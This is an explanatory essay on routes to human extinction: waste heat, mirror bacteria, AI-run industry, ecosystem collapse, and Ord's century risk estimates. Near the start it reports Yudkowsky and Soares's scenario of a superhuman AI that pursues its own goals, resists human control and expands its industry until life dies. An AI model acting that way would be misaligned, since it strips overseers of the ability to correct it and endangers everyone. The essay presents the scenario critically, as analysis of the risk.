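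People would have good reason to stop it long before then, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that they could not. In their view, an AI much more capable than humans would pursue its own goals and resist control. Its factories and power stations could multiply until the main limit on their growth was how fast the Earth can shed heat. People and other living things would die as a side effect, because the machines would not need a mild climate.

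Machines could tolerate far more waste heat than life could. A bare surface at 100°C radiates about 1,100 watts per square metre. After subtracting the sunlight the Earth absorbs, that would allow more than 20,000 times today's energy use, if no steam or other gas trapped the heat. If industry kept growing until its own equipment overheated, it would kill nearly everything on the surface first.

The physics of this scenario is sound, but its speed is uncertain. In sunny places, a solar panel generates the energy used to make it in about a year, so energy alone doesn't rule out yearly doubling. But an industry that copies itself must also reproduce its mines, refineries, chip factories, ships and robots, and the slowest of these would limit the growth of the whole industry. The world's solar capacity has recently doubled about every three years, with inputs from the whole economy. At its fastest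 sustained pace, China's economy took about seven years to double. Forethought's estimate assumes that AI can do all the mental work and robots all the physical work. That would remove some of these delays, but not the time needed to dig a mine.

The scenario also depends on the industry having a reason to stay on Earth. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so any industry that needed much more energy would do better in space. This only partly reduces the risk, because the industry would first have to build rockets and factories on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that AI would escape human control and place no value on living things. Neither follows from fast industrial growth, and people who kept control could reserve land for wildlife or limit waste heat by law.

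### Which route has the most evidence?

Waste heat is the best supported of these threats, because it is measurable and the laws of physics allow no exception. Mirror bacteria come second, because ordinary bacteria show that microbes can copy themselves and laboratories have made large mirror molecules, but no one has tested a mirror cell. AI-run industry ranks third because people have automated parts of many factories but have never built an industry that reproduces itself. Machines that consume the biosphere come last, since nobody has built one or published a complete working design.

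| Route | Demonstrated | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Waste heat | Energy use heats the planet; enough of it would end life at the surface | Centuries of steady growth, all of it on Earth |
| Mirror bacteria | Mirror proteins and DNA exist; mirror proteins often fail to trigger antibodies | A living mirror cell; its ability to find food, spread and kill many species |
| AI-run industry | Robots, automated factories, fast growth in single industries | A whole industry that doubles every year, beyond human control |
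| Machines that eat living matter | Living cells copy themselves with molecular machinery | Nearly everything else |

The order of urgency is different. At present growth rates, people have centuries to change course on waste heat, but there might be no time to act after the first escape of a mirror bacterium that could live in the wild. Such a bacterium is also the easiest of the four dangers to avoid, because it can't arise unless somebody makes it and a ban would harm hardly anyone.

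## Would humanity survive a mass extinction?

Humanity would probably survive most kinds of mass extinction, although billions of people could die. People can store food, build shelters and protect the few species they eat. These advantages would help least if the cause also killed people directly, as mirror bacteria might, or if it left nowhere cool enough to live.

### Mass death, collapse and extinction

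In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues provisionally define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a quarter of the world's population and severely disrupts systems such as the food supply. They acknowledge that the 25% threshold is partly arbitrary. Their working definition of societal collapse is the failure or breakup of states, with lasting losses, and it can also cause many deaths.

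Mass death and collapse can both happen without causing extinction. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's people in the 14th century, yet most European states survived. The table shows how many of today's 8.3 billion people would be left after even greater losses.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | When the world last had about that many people |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.2 billion | 2001 |
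| 90% | 830 million | 18th century |
| 99% | 83 million | about 3,000 years ago |
| 99.95% | 4 million | about 10,000 years ago |

Four million survivors of a modern catastrophe would know far more than the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 years ago, but they would have less wildlife to hunt and might live in small groups far apart. Such groups can die out one at a time. The Norse settlements in Greenland disappeared in the 15th century, though the Inuit there survived. But a disputed 2023 genetic study by Wangjie Hu and colleagues suggests that human ancestors numbered only about 1,300 breeding adults for more than 100,000 years.

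### The case for survival

In The Conversation's *Will humans go extinct?*, the palaeontologist Nicholas Longrich gives the main reasons for optimism. People live on every continent and in almost every habitat, so survivors of a regional disaster could resettle the damaged area. They are also numerous and eat thousands of species. Most importantly, they can change their behaviour within years or even minutes, while other animals mostly depend on evolution to adapt. Longrich thinks that with ten years' warning of an asteroid, people could store enough food to save much or most of the population.

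Salon (2002) quotes another palaeontologist, Peter Ward, calling humans "functionally extinction-proof". This is too strong, because human intelligence has also produced weapons that no earlier species had to survive.

Scientific American's *Can Humans Survive Mass Extinction?* reports that the writer Annalee Newitz began a book on the subject believing that humanity was doomed, but came to think it would probably survive. Newitz argues partly from the fact that life has recovered from about half a dozen worldwide disasters. This is poor evidence that any one species will survive, since the worst of those disasters killed off most of the species alive at the time.

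Relying on a few crops could be an advantage in a mass extinction. Wheat, rice and maize supply more than 40% of the calories people eat, and none needs insect pollination. *Ecological collapse is not an existential risk* argues that if nearly all wild species vanished, people would closely manage the few that kept them alive, so the result would resemble a farming disaster. This is plausible if people slowly replaced wild habitat with farms, but much less so if the extinction were sudden, because whatever killed most wild plants would probably kill crops too.

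Depending on so few crops is also dangerous. A single plant disease ruined Ireland's potatoes in the 1840s, and about a million people died in the famine that followed.

### Which traits helped animals survive?

A wide geographic range helps a species much less in a mass extinction than in ordinary times, according to *Selectivity of mass extinctions* (Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues, 2023). *How predictable are mass extinction events?* also finds that mass extinctions are exceptions to the usual rule that a wide range aids survival, though *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions* still finds some benefit among molluscs. A wide range protects a species from local disasters, but a global disaster can strike everywhere at once. The human range should still help, because few disasters would hit the tropics, the high mountains and the Arctic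 equally hard.

Our body size is more worrying. The end-Cretaceous extinction selectively killed animals above roughly 20–25 kg, according to *Ecological Interactions in Dinosaur Communities*, and the average person weighs about 50 kg. But Payne and colleagues report that while larger fish, lizards and snakes suffered more than small ones, size made no difference among clams and snails.

Large animals need a lot of food and can't easily hide. Small mammals probably survived the months after the impact by sheltering underground in torpor, a state in which the body uses very little energy. *Phoenix from the Ashes* argues that the only alternative was an enormous store of food. People can't enter torpor, but they have such stores.

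Diet mattered as well as size. The dinosaur *Infernogallus jamesi* weighed only about 12 kg but still died out. *Fruit-eating adaptations in a Late Cretaceous oviraptorosaur (Theropoda)* suggests that it ate mainly fruit flesh, which is available only at certain times, rather than seeds, which last much longer. Small, unspecialised meat-eaters and omnivores may have had better chances, according to *A late Paleocene probable metatherian (?deltatheroidan) survivor of the Cretaceous mass extinction*. Humans have an advantage in diet because they eat almost anything and their main stored food, grain, consists of seeds.

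Some animals survived the Cretaceous–Palaeogene mass extinction despite traits that usually make survival less likely. Most surviving mammals did not depend on trees, but early relatives of primates may have, according to *Ecological selectivity and the evolution of mammalian substrate preference*. *Night lizards survived the Cretaceous–Palaeogene mass extinction near the asteroid impact* reports that these lizards probably had small ranges and few young, so luck may have played a large part in their survival.

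These patterns only partly carry over to people. Size and range matter because they affect whether an animal can find food and shelter, and technology changes how people get both. No fossil species farmed or built on a human scale, so the fossil record can't show how much technology would help. It does suggest starvation is one of the main dangers to prepare for.

### Could farming fail everywhere at once?

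The main reason to doubt that humanity would survive a mass extinction is that eight billion people depend on farming, which needs soil, rain, insects and a fairly stable climate. Chapelboro's *Science says why biodiversity matters to you* reports that 14 of the 18 ways nature supports people were in long-term decline when IPBES reviewed them in 2019.

Most of these losses would not threaten humanity's existence on their own:

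- **Pollinators.** Marcelo Aizen and colleagues estimated in 2009 that losing all animal pollinators would directly reduce crop production by 3–8%. The effect on health would be greater, because many fruits, nuts and vegetables need pollinators. Matthew Smith and colleagues estimated in 2015 that poorer diets would cause about 1.4 million extra deaths a year.
- **Fisheries.** Fish supply about 17% of the animal protein people eat, but only about 7% of all protein. Some coastal countries depend on them far more.
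- **Soil.** Erosion usually lowers harvests over decades, which gives farmers some time to respond.

The losses would be much worse if they happened together. If the loss of pollinators cut the food supply by 8%, the end of fishing by 2%, poor soil by 20% and a worse climate by 25%, the supply would fall to 54% of its present level (0.92 × 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.75). That would cause a terrible famine if people kept using crops as they do now.

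But people feed many crops to animals or turn them into fuel. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that growing crops only for people to eat could provide up to 70% more calories. In this example, that would bring the supply back to about 92% of today's. Many people could still starve if they couldn't afford the food or if governments stopped exporting it.

### Which planetary boundaries could threaten humanity?

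*Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse* (Kareiva and Carranza, 2018) asks which of the planetary boundaries could threaten humanity's existence. It rules out nitrogen, phosphorus, biodiversity, land use, aerosols and chemical pollution, and notes that the ozone layer is recovering. That leaves climate change, fresh water and ocean acidification.

They think people usually respond well when harm is quick and obvious. The London smog of 1952 killed 12,000 people, and Britain soon passed laws to control pollution. Climate change is harder to manage because much of the harm comes long after the emissions, and because warming can cause more warming, for example by melting ice that reflects sunlight. They also worry about problems that combine, such as heavier rain and ageing dams.

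Kareiva and Carranza found no mechanism by which losing half of all species would end civilisation, especially if the number of species in each place stayed about the same, but they think losing 90% could be apocalyptic. A mass extinction of 75% of species falls between these figures, so their review doesn't settle whether people would survive one.

They also use "existential" broadly, to include the end of civilisation in a single region, which is far less severe than human extinction. Their main argument weakens their case for ruling out biodiversity loss. If the greatest danger comes from interactions that scientists have not yet noticed, the lack of a known mechanism is not very reassuring.

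### Extreme warming and its critics

Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst possible outcomes of climate change. They estimate that by 2070, about 2 billion people could live in places with an average yearly temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million now. They also cite a 2018 study of the four largest maize exporters by Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues. It estimated a 7% chance that all four would lose more than 10% of their harvest in the same year with 2°C of warming, and an 86% chance with 4°C.

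Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie object in a published reply, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, that extreme scenarios already get too much attention. They consider the emissions behind the 2 billion figure implausible. With more realistic emissions, they expect 2.1–3.5°C of warming by 2100, and they cite estimates that this would cost 2–15% of world economic output. They also warn that exaggerated fears can do harm, as when fears of overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy.

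Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Reply to Burgess et al* that a catastrophe doesn't require high emissions. It could also come from an unexpectedly strong climate response, severe impacts, fragile societies or bad decisions. If emissions and these four factors each had a 99% chance of turning out safely, the chance of a catastrophe would still be about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵).

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes both the 99% figure and that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe required two particular failures, and these were independent, the chance would be only 1 in 10,000. Burgess and colleagues are probably right about emissions, since current policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, but that doesn't answer the point about fragile societies.

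Other replies were about how to study and discuss the risk. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, feared that a focus on catastrophe could leave people hopeless and stop them acting. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, said that there is no strong evidence for this and that studies comparing hopeful and fearful messages have had mixed results.

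Nobody has a reliable probability for any of these outcomes. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* calls societal collapse from climate change a "non-negligible risk" but does not try to estimate its probability. Beard, Holt and colleagues point out that there is no way to verify claims that climate change is an imminent threat to humanity.

Humans might survive even warming severe enough to cause a mass extinction. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that 11–12°C of warming would bring potentially lethal heat and humidity to the places where most people now live. Some people could survive on cooler land nearer the poles, but moving billions there and feeding them would be far harder.

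### The UK security assessment

The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) describes a "reasonable worst case" for food and security. It concludes with high confidence that every critical ecosystem is on a path to collapse, meaning a loss of function that people can't repair. Confidence about when this might happen is low.

The assessment lists six regions as critical for Britain: the Amazon, the Congo Basin, the Himalayas, the coral reefs and mangroves of South East Asia, and the northern forests of Russia and Canada. According to the assessment, there is a "realistic possibility" (about a 40–50% chance, as British intelligence reports use the term) that the reefs and northern forests will start to collapse from 2030, and the rainforests and mangroves from 2050. Several could collapse at about the same time because they face the same pressures. Britain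 imports 40% of its food, so it could struggle to feed its people if countries competed for supplies.

The assessment warns of hunger and conflict but makes no claim about human extinction. The UK government states that it is "not a scientific report". The 81 experts consulted for it voted on which features of an ecosystem would matter most to Britain, not on how likely a collapse was.

The government published the assessment months late and only after a freedom of information request, according to The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds*. A petition for a national briefing on climate and nature risks later received more than 130,000 signatures, and Parliament scheduled a debate on it for 16 November 2026, according to the House of Commons Library's *UK-EU agri-food agreement*.

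### Food without sunlight

A sudden loss of sunlight would be harder to survive than a slow decline in harvests. The world stores about 900 million tonnes of grain between harvests. If people ate all of it, it would give everyone enough calories for about six months. Slaughtering all the world's livestock would add roughly six weeks. If photosynthesis stopped for 20 months, as in some simulations of the asteroid impact, the grain could keep only about 30% of people alive until plants began to grow again. The same grain could feed 83 million people, 1% of today's population, for about 50 years if it didn't spoil.

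The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce looked for ways to feed everyone in their book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014). Their main idea is to use energy that is already stored in dead plants and fossil fuels:

1. People eat stored food while they build new production.
2. They grow mushrooms on logs, and use enzymes to turn wood and other plant fibre into sugar.
3. They feed natural gas to bacteria, which produce edible protein.
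4. They give leaves and other material that people can't digest to cattle or insects, then eat the animals.

There is enough raw material for food. The world's plants contain about 900 billion tonnes of dry matter, and people need about 1.6 billion tonnes of dry food a year. If only 1% of the plant matter became food, it would feed everyone for more than five years.

The greatest difficulty is producing enough food quickly. People now cut about 2 billion dry tonnes of wood a year. Even if a quarter of that weight became food, it would meet less than a third of humanity's food needs. Juan García Martínez and colleagues estimated in 2022 that after a year of emergency construction, factories growing bacteria on natural gas could meet only 7–11% of the world's protein needs.

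Seaweed could grow faster if some light remained. In 2024, Florian Jehn and colleagues simulated seaweed farms after a large nuclear war. They found that within 9–14 months the farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of human food demand, though people could eat only part of this directly because seaweed contains so much iodine.

These plans also assume that factories, transport and trade keep working, which is doubtful after a nuclear war. Countries with food might refuse to share it, and hardly anyone has tested the plans on a large scale.

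The plans are much more convincing as a way to prevent extinction than as a way to save everyone. Mushroom farms already produce more than 40 million tonnes a year, mostly on straw, sawdust and other waste. That provides enough calories for more than 10 million people, although nobody could stay healthy on mushrooms alone.

### War and failed recovery

Damage to the biosphere could also threaten humanity indirectly by making war more likely. In an example given by the UK government, heat, drought and fires destroyed 17% of Russia's wheat in 2010. Russia banned wheat exports, and prices rose sharply around the world. This was one of many factors that contributed to the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011.

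The broader evidence suggests that climate has a real but modest effect on armed conflict. In 2019, Katharine Mach and colleagues asked 11 experts how much climate had influenced conflict within countries over the past century. The experts' best estimates ranged from 3% to 20% of the risk, and they thought poverty and weak government mattered much more. Civil wars are very different from nuclear wars, so these estimates are of little use for judging the risk of nuclear war, the most dangerous case.

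Even a small increase in the yearly chance of nuclear war could matter over a long period. If the chance were 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one war in a century would be 39%. If food shortages raised the yearly chance to 0.6%, the chance over a century would rise to 45%. Most of the added risk would be of mass death, not extinction.

A damaged biosphere could also make it harder to recover from another disaster. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, one that is manageable in good times but dangerous after a disaster. A country that can import food might cope with poor soil and drought, but the survivors of a nuclear war might not. Solar geoengineering would carry a similar risk, because the planet would warm rapidly if a war stopped the spraying.

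Hunting could not feed a large number of survivors. If people could sustainably kill a fifth of the world's 20 million tonnes of wild land mammals each year and eat half of each animal, the meat would feed only about 4 million people. A mass extinction could leave far fewer of these animals, so larger groups would have to farm.

Farming needs a fairly steady climate. Kemp and colleagues note that large farming societies arose only after the climate became more stable about 12,000 years ago. An unstable climate could therefore keep survivors from rebuilding. But they would already have crops, livestock and some knowledge of farming, none of which the first farmers had. No global collapse has ever happened, so the evidence that humanity might never recover from one is mostly theoretical.

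### When people and nature have different fates

*Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (Baum and Handoh, 2014) proposes separate boundaries for people and nature. Researchers who study catastrophic risk usually try to lower the chance of a disaster instead of setting safe limits. Baum and Handoh combine the two approaches by estimating the probability of crossing each threshold, since nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are.

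Their main example is phosphorus, which farmers use as fertiliser. Disrupting its natural cycle could do great harm to nature but might not be a catastrophe for humanity. They leave open whether a catastrophe for nature would usually cause one for people. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* reports that the two fields still tend not to engage with each other.

The table applies their distinction to some of the dangers in earlier sections.

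| | Humanity survives | Humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|
| **Most species survive** | A regional war or famine | A disease that kills only people |
| **Most species die out** | Slow clearing of nearly all wild land | A runaway greenhouse, or possibly mirror bacteria |

If a disease killed all people but no other species, hunting, fishing and land clearing would stop at once, and forests would begin to spread over abandoned fields. A few species would die out with humans, including the body louse, which lives only on people. Maize would probably disappear too, because it can't scatter its own seeds.

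Some of the damage would continue without people. Rats would still eat the eggs of island birds, and most of the extra carbon dioxide would stay in the air and sea for centuries. Species with too little habitat left could still die out before the forests grew back.

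## What does the growth of human power say about long-term existential risk?

People are probably now a greater danger to their own survival than asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards. The best evidence is that the natural risk must be small, since humans have survived it for at least 200,000 years. The growth of human impact on the biosphere is much weaker evidence, because most of that impact comes from feeding and housing people, and very little of it could kill everyone.

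### The argument from growing power

The argument has four steps:

1. Human power over the biosphere has grown enormously in a short time.
2. The power to alter the world is also the power to destroy it.
3. Restraint has grown more slowly than power.
4. The main threat to humanity therefore now comes from people.

In *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the philosopher Toby Ord says that human power has grown exponentially by many measures, while hardly anyone would say the same of human wisdom or institutions. Carl Sagan made a similar argument in the 1980s, which Ord takes up.

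The growth in human power is the easiest step in the argument to establish. By MacCready's count, people and their animals went from under 0.1% to 98% of the weight of land vertebrates. World energy use has grown 33-fold since 1800.

### Use and destruction

Animal weight measures how much of the world people use, not how much they could destroy. If a country doubled its cattle herd, humans and livestock would make up a larger share of animal weight, but the country would be no more dangerous. Something very dangerous can also weigh very little. The world's nuclear warheads weigh a tiny fraction of what its cattle weigh, and a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror-image molecules, would weigh about a trillionth of a gram.

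People and domesticated mammals already made up about three quarters of the weight of land mammals in 1850, when nobody had a weapon that could threaten humanity. Since then, that share has had little room to rise, while weapons have become far more destructive.

The growth of human power and long-term existential risk have common causes. Cheap energy, science and large organisations let humanity feed eight billion people and also build nuclear missiles. But the number of people it takes to cause a worldwide disaster would be a better measure of danger than overall human power. It takes billions of people to clear most wild land, but a few leaders could start a nuclear war, and a small team might one day be able to release an engineered disease.

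Killing many people is still much easier than killing everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) point out in *Extinction of the human species* that to cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill nearly everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Nobody has shown that any existing technology could do this.

### Has restraint kept up?

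Restraint has no unit, so nobody can plot it on a chart beside energy use. The examples point both ways.

Some safeguards against biological risks are alarmingly weak. Wiblin and colleagues report that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British high-security laboratory through a badly maintained pipe, and it leaked again two weeks after the laboratory got its licence back. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says that after Covid, Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for future pandemics.

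Other examples are more encouraging. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the number of warheads fell from more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500. Scientists who had hoped to build mirror cells called for a halt before anyone had made one.

Restraint also doesn't have to grow as fast as power. A treaty that keeps every country from using nuclear weapons works just as well when the weapons are twice as powerful. It is a harder problem that more people may need to show restraint. Suppose that any group able to make a catastrophic disease has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in a given year. With ten such groups, the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000. With 10,000 groups, it is about 1 in 100, even though each group is as careful as before.

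### The limit on natural risk

If the yearly chance of extinction is p, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − p. The chance of surviving 200,000 years, a cautious figure for the age of our species, is

(1 − p)^200,000

| Yearly chance of extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% |

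If the natural risk of extinction were high, people would almost certainly have died out by now. This reasoning applies to all natural dangers combined, including any that nobody has discovered.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall, gives upper limits on that rate, which depend on when the human record is taken to begin.

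| Start of the record | Length (years) | Yearly risk almost certainly below | Yearly risk probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 255,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

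"Probably" in the last column means that if the risk were any higher, people would have had at most a 10% chance of surviving as long as they have. This is not quite the same as a 90% chance that the risk is lower, because that chance also depends on how likely a high risk seemed beforehand.

The limit based on the whole genus is less convincing than the others, because the survival of a group of species is a poor guide to the risk facing any one of them. Several human species, including *Homo erectus*, died out during those 2 million years even though the genus survived.

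Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against other evidence. Human species and their close extinct relatives typically lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. By a broad definition, there have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as once every 17,000 years, in which case people have already lived through about a dozen.

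### Only survivors can ask

Any species that studies its own record will find that it has survived, because an extinct species cannot study its record. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, any species that had just developed it would find a 200,000-year record of survival, however dangerous its past had been, so it could learn nothing about the risk from that record.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limits. In their simplest model, a species has the same chance of developing science every year. Even if that chance is extremely small, the "probably below" limit for the 200,000-year record rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the stricter limit only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

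The effect is small because survivors of a very dangerous world would usually have a short history. Suppose species last 1,000 years on average, while developing science takes a million years on average. A few lucky species would develop science before dying out, and nearly all of those would do so within a few thousand years. Humans took far longer, which is evidence that their world was not so dangerous.

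The distortion becomes severe only if early science is virtually impossible. The researchers reject that idea because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. They argue that if the timing of that change varied so much, science could have come earlier too.

That argument is reasonable but not decisive, since making art is very different from doing science. If science had to wait for farming, and farming had to wait for the stable climate of the past 12,000 years, its timing depended less on chance than in the simplest model. The fossil records of other species are better evidence, because how long *Homo erectus* survived has little to do with whether modern humans can ask the question.

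The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that natural disasters could now do more harm because modern societies depend on fragile systems. A volcanic winter like those hunter-gatherers survived could now cause a famine, which could lead to nuclear war.

The record is far too short to estimate the risk from new dangers well. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the same formula, surviving that long makes a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 35 unlikely, but it is too little evidence to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from 1 in a million.

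Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to show how easily a new danger could exceed the natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption that nobody knows how to check.

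### Ord's estimates for this century

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the chance that each of the main dangers will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. He counts permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes, as well as extinction.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
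| All natural causes together | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

If the dangers were independent, these figures would combine to about 18%, close to Ord's total of 1 in 6. AI accounts for more than half of the total. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together account for about 2% of it.

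Ord calls the numbers subjective and says readers need not accept them. He published them because words like "serious" could mean anything from one in ten to one in a million. For natural dangers, he relied partly on the survival record. For AI, he multiplied two guesses: a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future.

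He rates engineered diseases hundreds of times as dangerous as natural ones because someone might design them to kill as many people as possible. Evolution favours germs that spread, and a germ that kills all its hosts can't keep spreading.

Ord's total of 1 in 6 also assumes that people will respond to the dangers. If people mostly kept ignoring the dangers, he would put the risk at about 1 in 3.

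### Revisions and criticism

In February 2024, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones so heavily that these changes would not alter them.

The estimated climate risk fell for two reasons. Emissions were heading for the lower part of the range that climate scientists had considered, partly because people had acted, and this made the world safer. Researchers had also narrowed their estimate of how much doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which meant that the risk had been lower than previously estimated all along.

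Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals raised nuclear risk. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear arms reduction, also withdrew its funding. In *The Precipice*, Ord rated the risk from nuclear war fairly low because he knew of no scientific account of how current arsenals could cause extinction, but larger arsenals could change that.

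Critics mostly think the numbers are too high or too precise. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the philosopher David Thorstad considers the estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. Ord writes that each figure could easily be three times higher or lower. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the blogger MichaelA finds this margin surprisingly narrow and thinks some estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

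Ranking dangers by uncertain estimates adds another bias, because a danger can top the list through error alone. Suppose ten dangers each carry a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and each estimate could be ten times too high or too low. The highest of the ten estimates will probably be several times too high.

A 2008 survey of specialists gave a similar total, a 19% chance of extinction before 2100, again mostly from new technology. This is weak support for Ord's estimate because the survey's organisers worked at the same Oxford institute as he did. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that forecasts of extinction from AI are useless to governments. Yet in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at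 10% or more. Ord's figure is therefore not eccentric, though the survey doesn't show that anyone can measure the risk.

A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* reached a similar ranking in October 2026. According to Williams (2026), in *Humanity could become extinct by 2100*, the commission identified 17 threats to health, two of which could in extreme cases cause extinction this century: nuclear war followed by famine, and biological weapons developed with AI. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, reports that the commission considers climate breakdown an extinction risk only in later centuries. The headline of Dockrill (2026), *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, attributes "extinction potential" to the two threats, but Williams writes that the experts think both outcomes improbable.

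Human-made risk would still exceed natural risk if Ord's total were 100 times too high, because the corrected total would be 1 in 600, well above his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural risk. To reject this conclusion, a critic would have to think that the total is more than 1,000 times too high, or that natural risk is much closer to its upper limit than Ord thinks.

### Why environmental damage ranks low

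Environmental damage is the most visible result of human power, but Ord puts the chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe at only 1 in 1,000, not counting climate change. The estimate covers overpopulation, shortages of critical resources and the loss of species.

Much of the damage to the biosphere has come from turning wild land into food, which has so far made humanity more numerous and harder to wipe out. The harm is also gradual, so people have time to respond. It also tends to limit itself, because if ruined farmland killed billions of people, the survivors would clear less land and burn less fuel, whereas a deadly virus would go on spreading.

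ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins find a direct link between environmental damage and human extinction implausible, though they think such damage could make civilisation considerably less resilient. MichaelA suspects that even Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is too high, but admits having no real argument for this. Ord's estimate is ten times his figure for all natural causes, mainly because he thinks that unprecedented damage could have effects nobody has foreseen. That possibility is a good reason not to put the risk at zero, but it is little help in choosing a number.

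The low ranking also depends on how Ord sorts the dangers. If crop failures led to a war in which someone released an engineered disease, the deaths would be counted under engineered pandemics. Ord estimates that great-power war, by making other dangers worse, adds more than one percentage point to existential risk this century, over ten times his figure for nuclear war itself. Environmental damage could add to existential risk in the same way, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

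### Power as protection

Human power can also reduce risk. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make craters on Earth, and proposed in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. By 2020, astronomers had found about 95% of the roughly 920 nearby asteroids between 1 and 10 km wide, and probably all four of those wider than 10 km. In an average century, the chance that an asteroid 10 km wide hits Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million. Ord estimates that the chance is at least 100 times lower for the next century, because none of the known asteroids of that size is on course to hit Earth.

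Finding an asteroid does not prevent an impact, and Ord found no proposed method that could deflect one large enough to threaten humanity. Large comets are about as likely to hit Earth as large asteroids and are harder to spot and deflect. With enough warning, though, people could at least store food.

Protection against natural risks can't make up for dangerous technology, because there is so little natural risk to remove. Ending all of it would lower the risk of extinction this century by about 1 in 10,000. A single new weapon with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction would add ten times as much risk as that would remove.

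Human power does more good when it protects people from human-made dangers. Before Covid, the fastest development of a new vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years. Several teams developed Covid vaccines within a year. Ord is also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and machines that read all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal an unknown germ before anyone falls ill. Neither would help an attacker much. Restoring forests and wildlife, however quickly, would make food supplies more secure but would not help stop a weapon.

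### If growth slows

Past growth need not continue. The human population may peak this century, growth in energy use has slowed, and there are far fewer nuclear warheads than in the 1980s. Forecasts of limits are also unreliable. Around 2002, MacCready expected world oil supplies to peak within 10 to 15 years, but output was still reaching new highs 20 years later.

Slower growth would not make people safe, because they would still know how to build weapons if their economies stopped growing. Even if the risk per century stayed constant, humanity's chance of having survived would fall over time. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have a 48% chance of surviving four centuries and a 16% chance of surviving ten. At 1 in 100 per century, it would have a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

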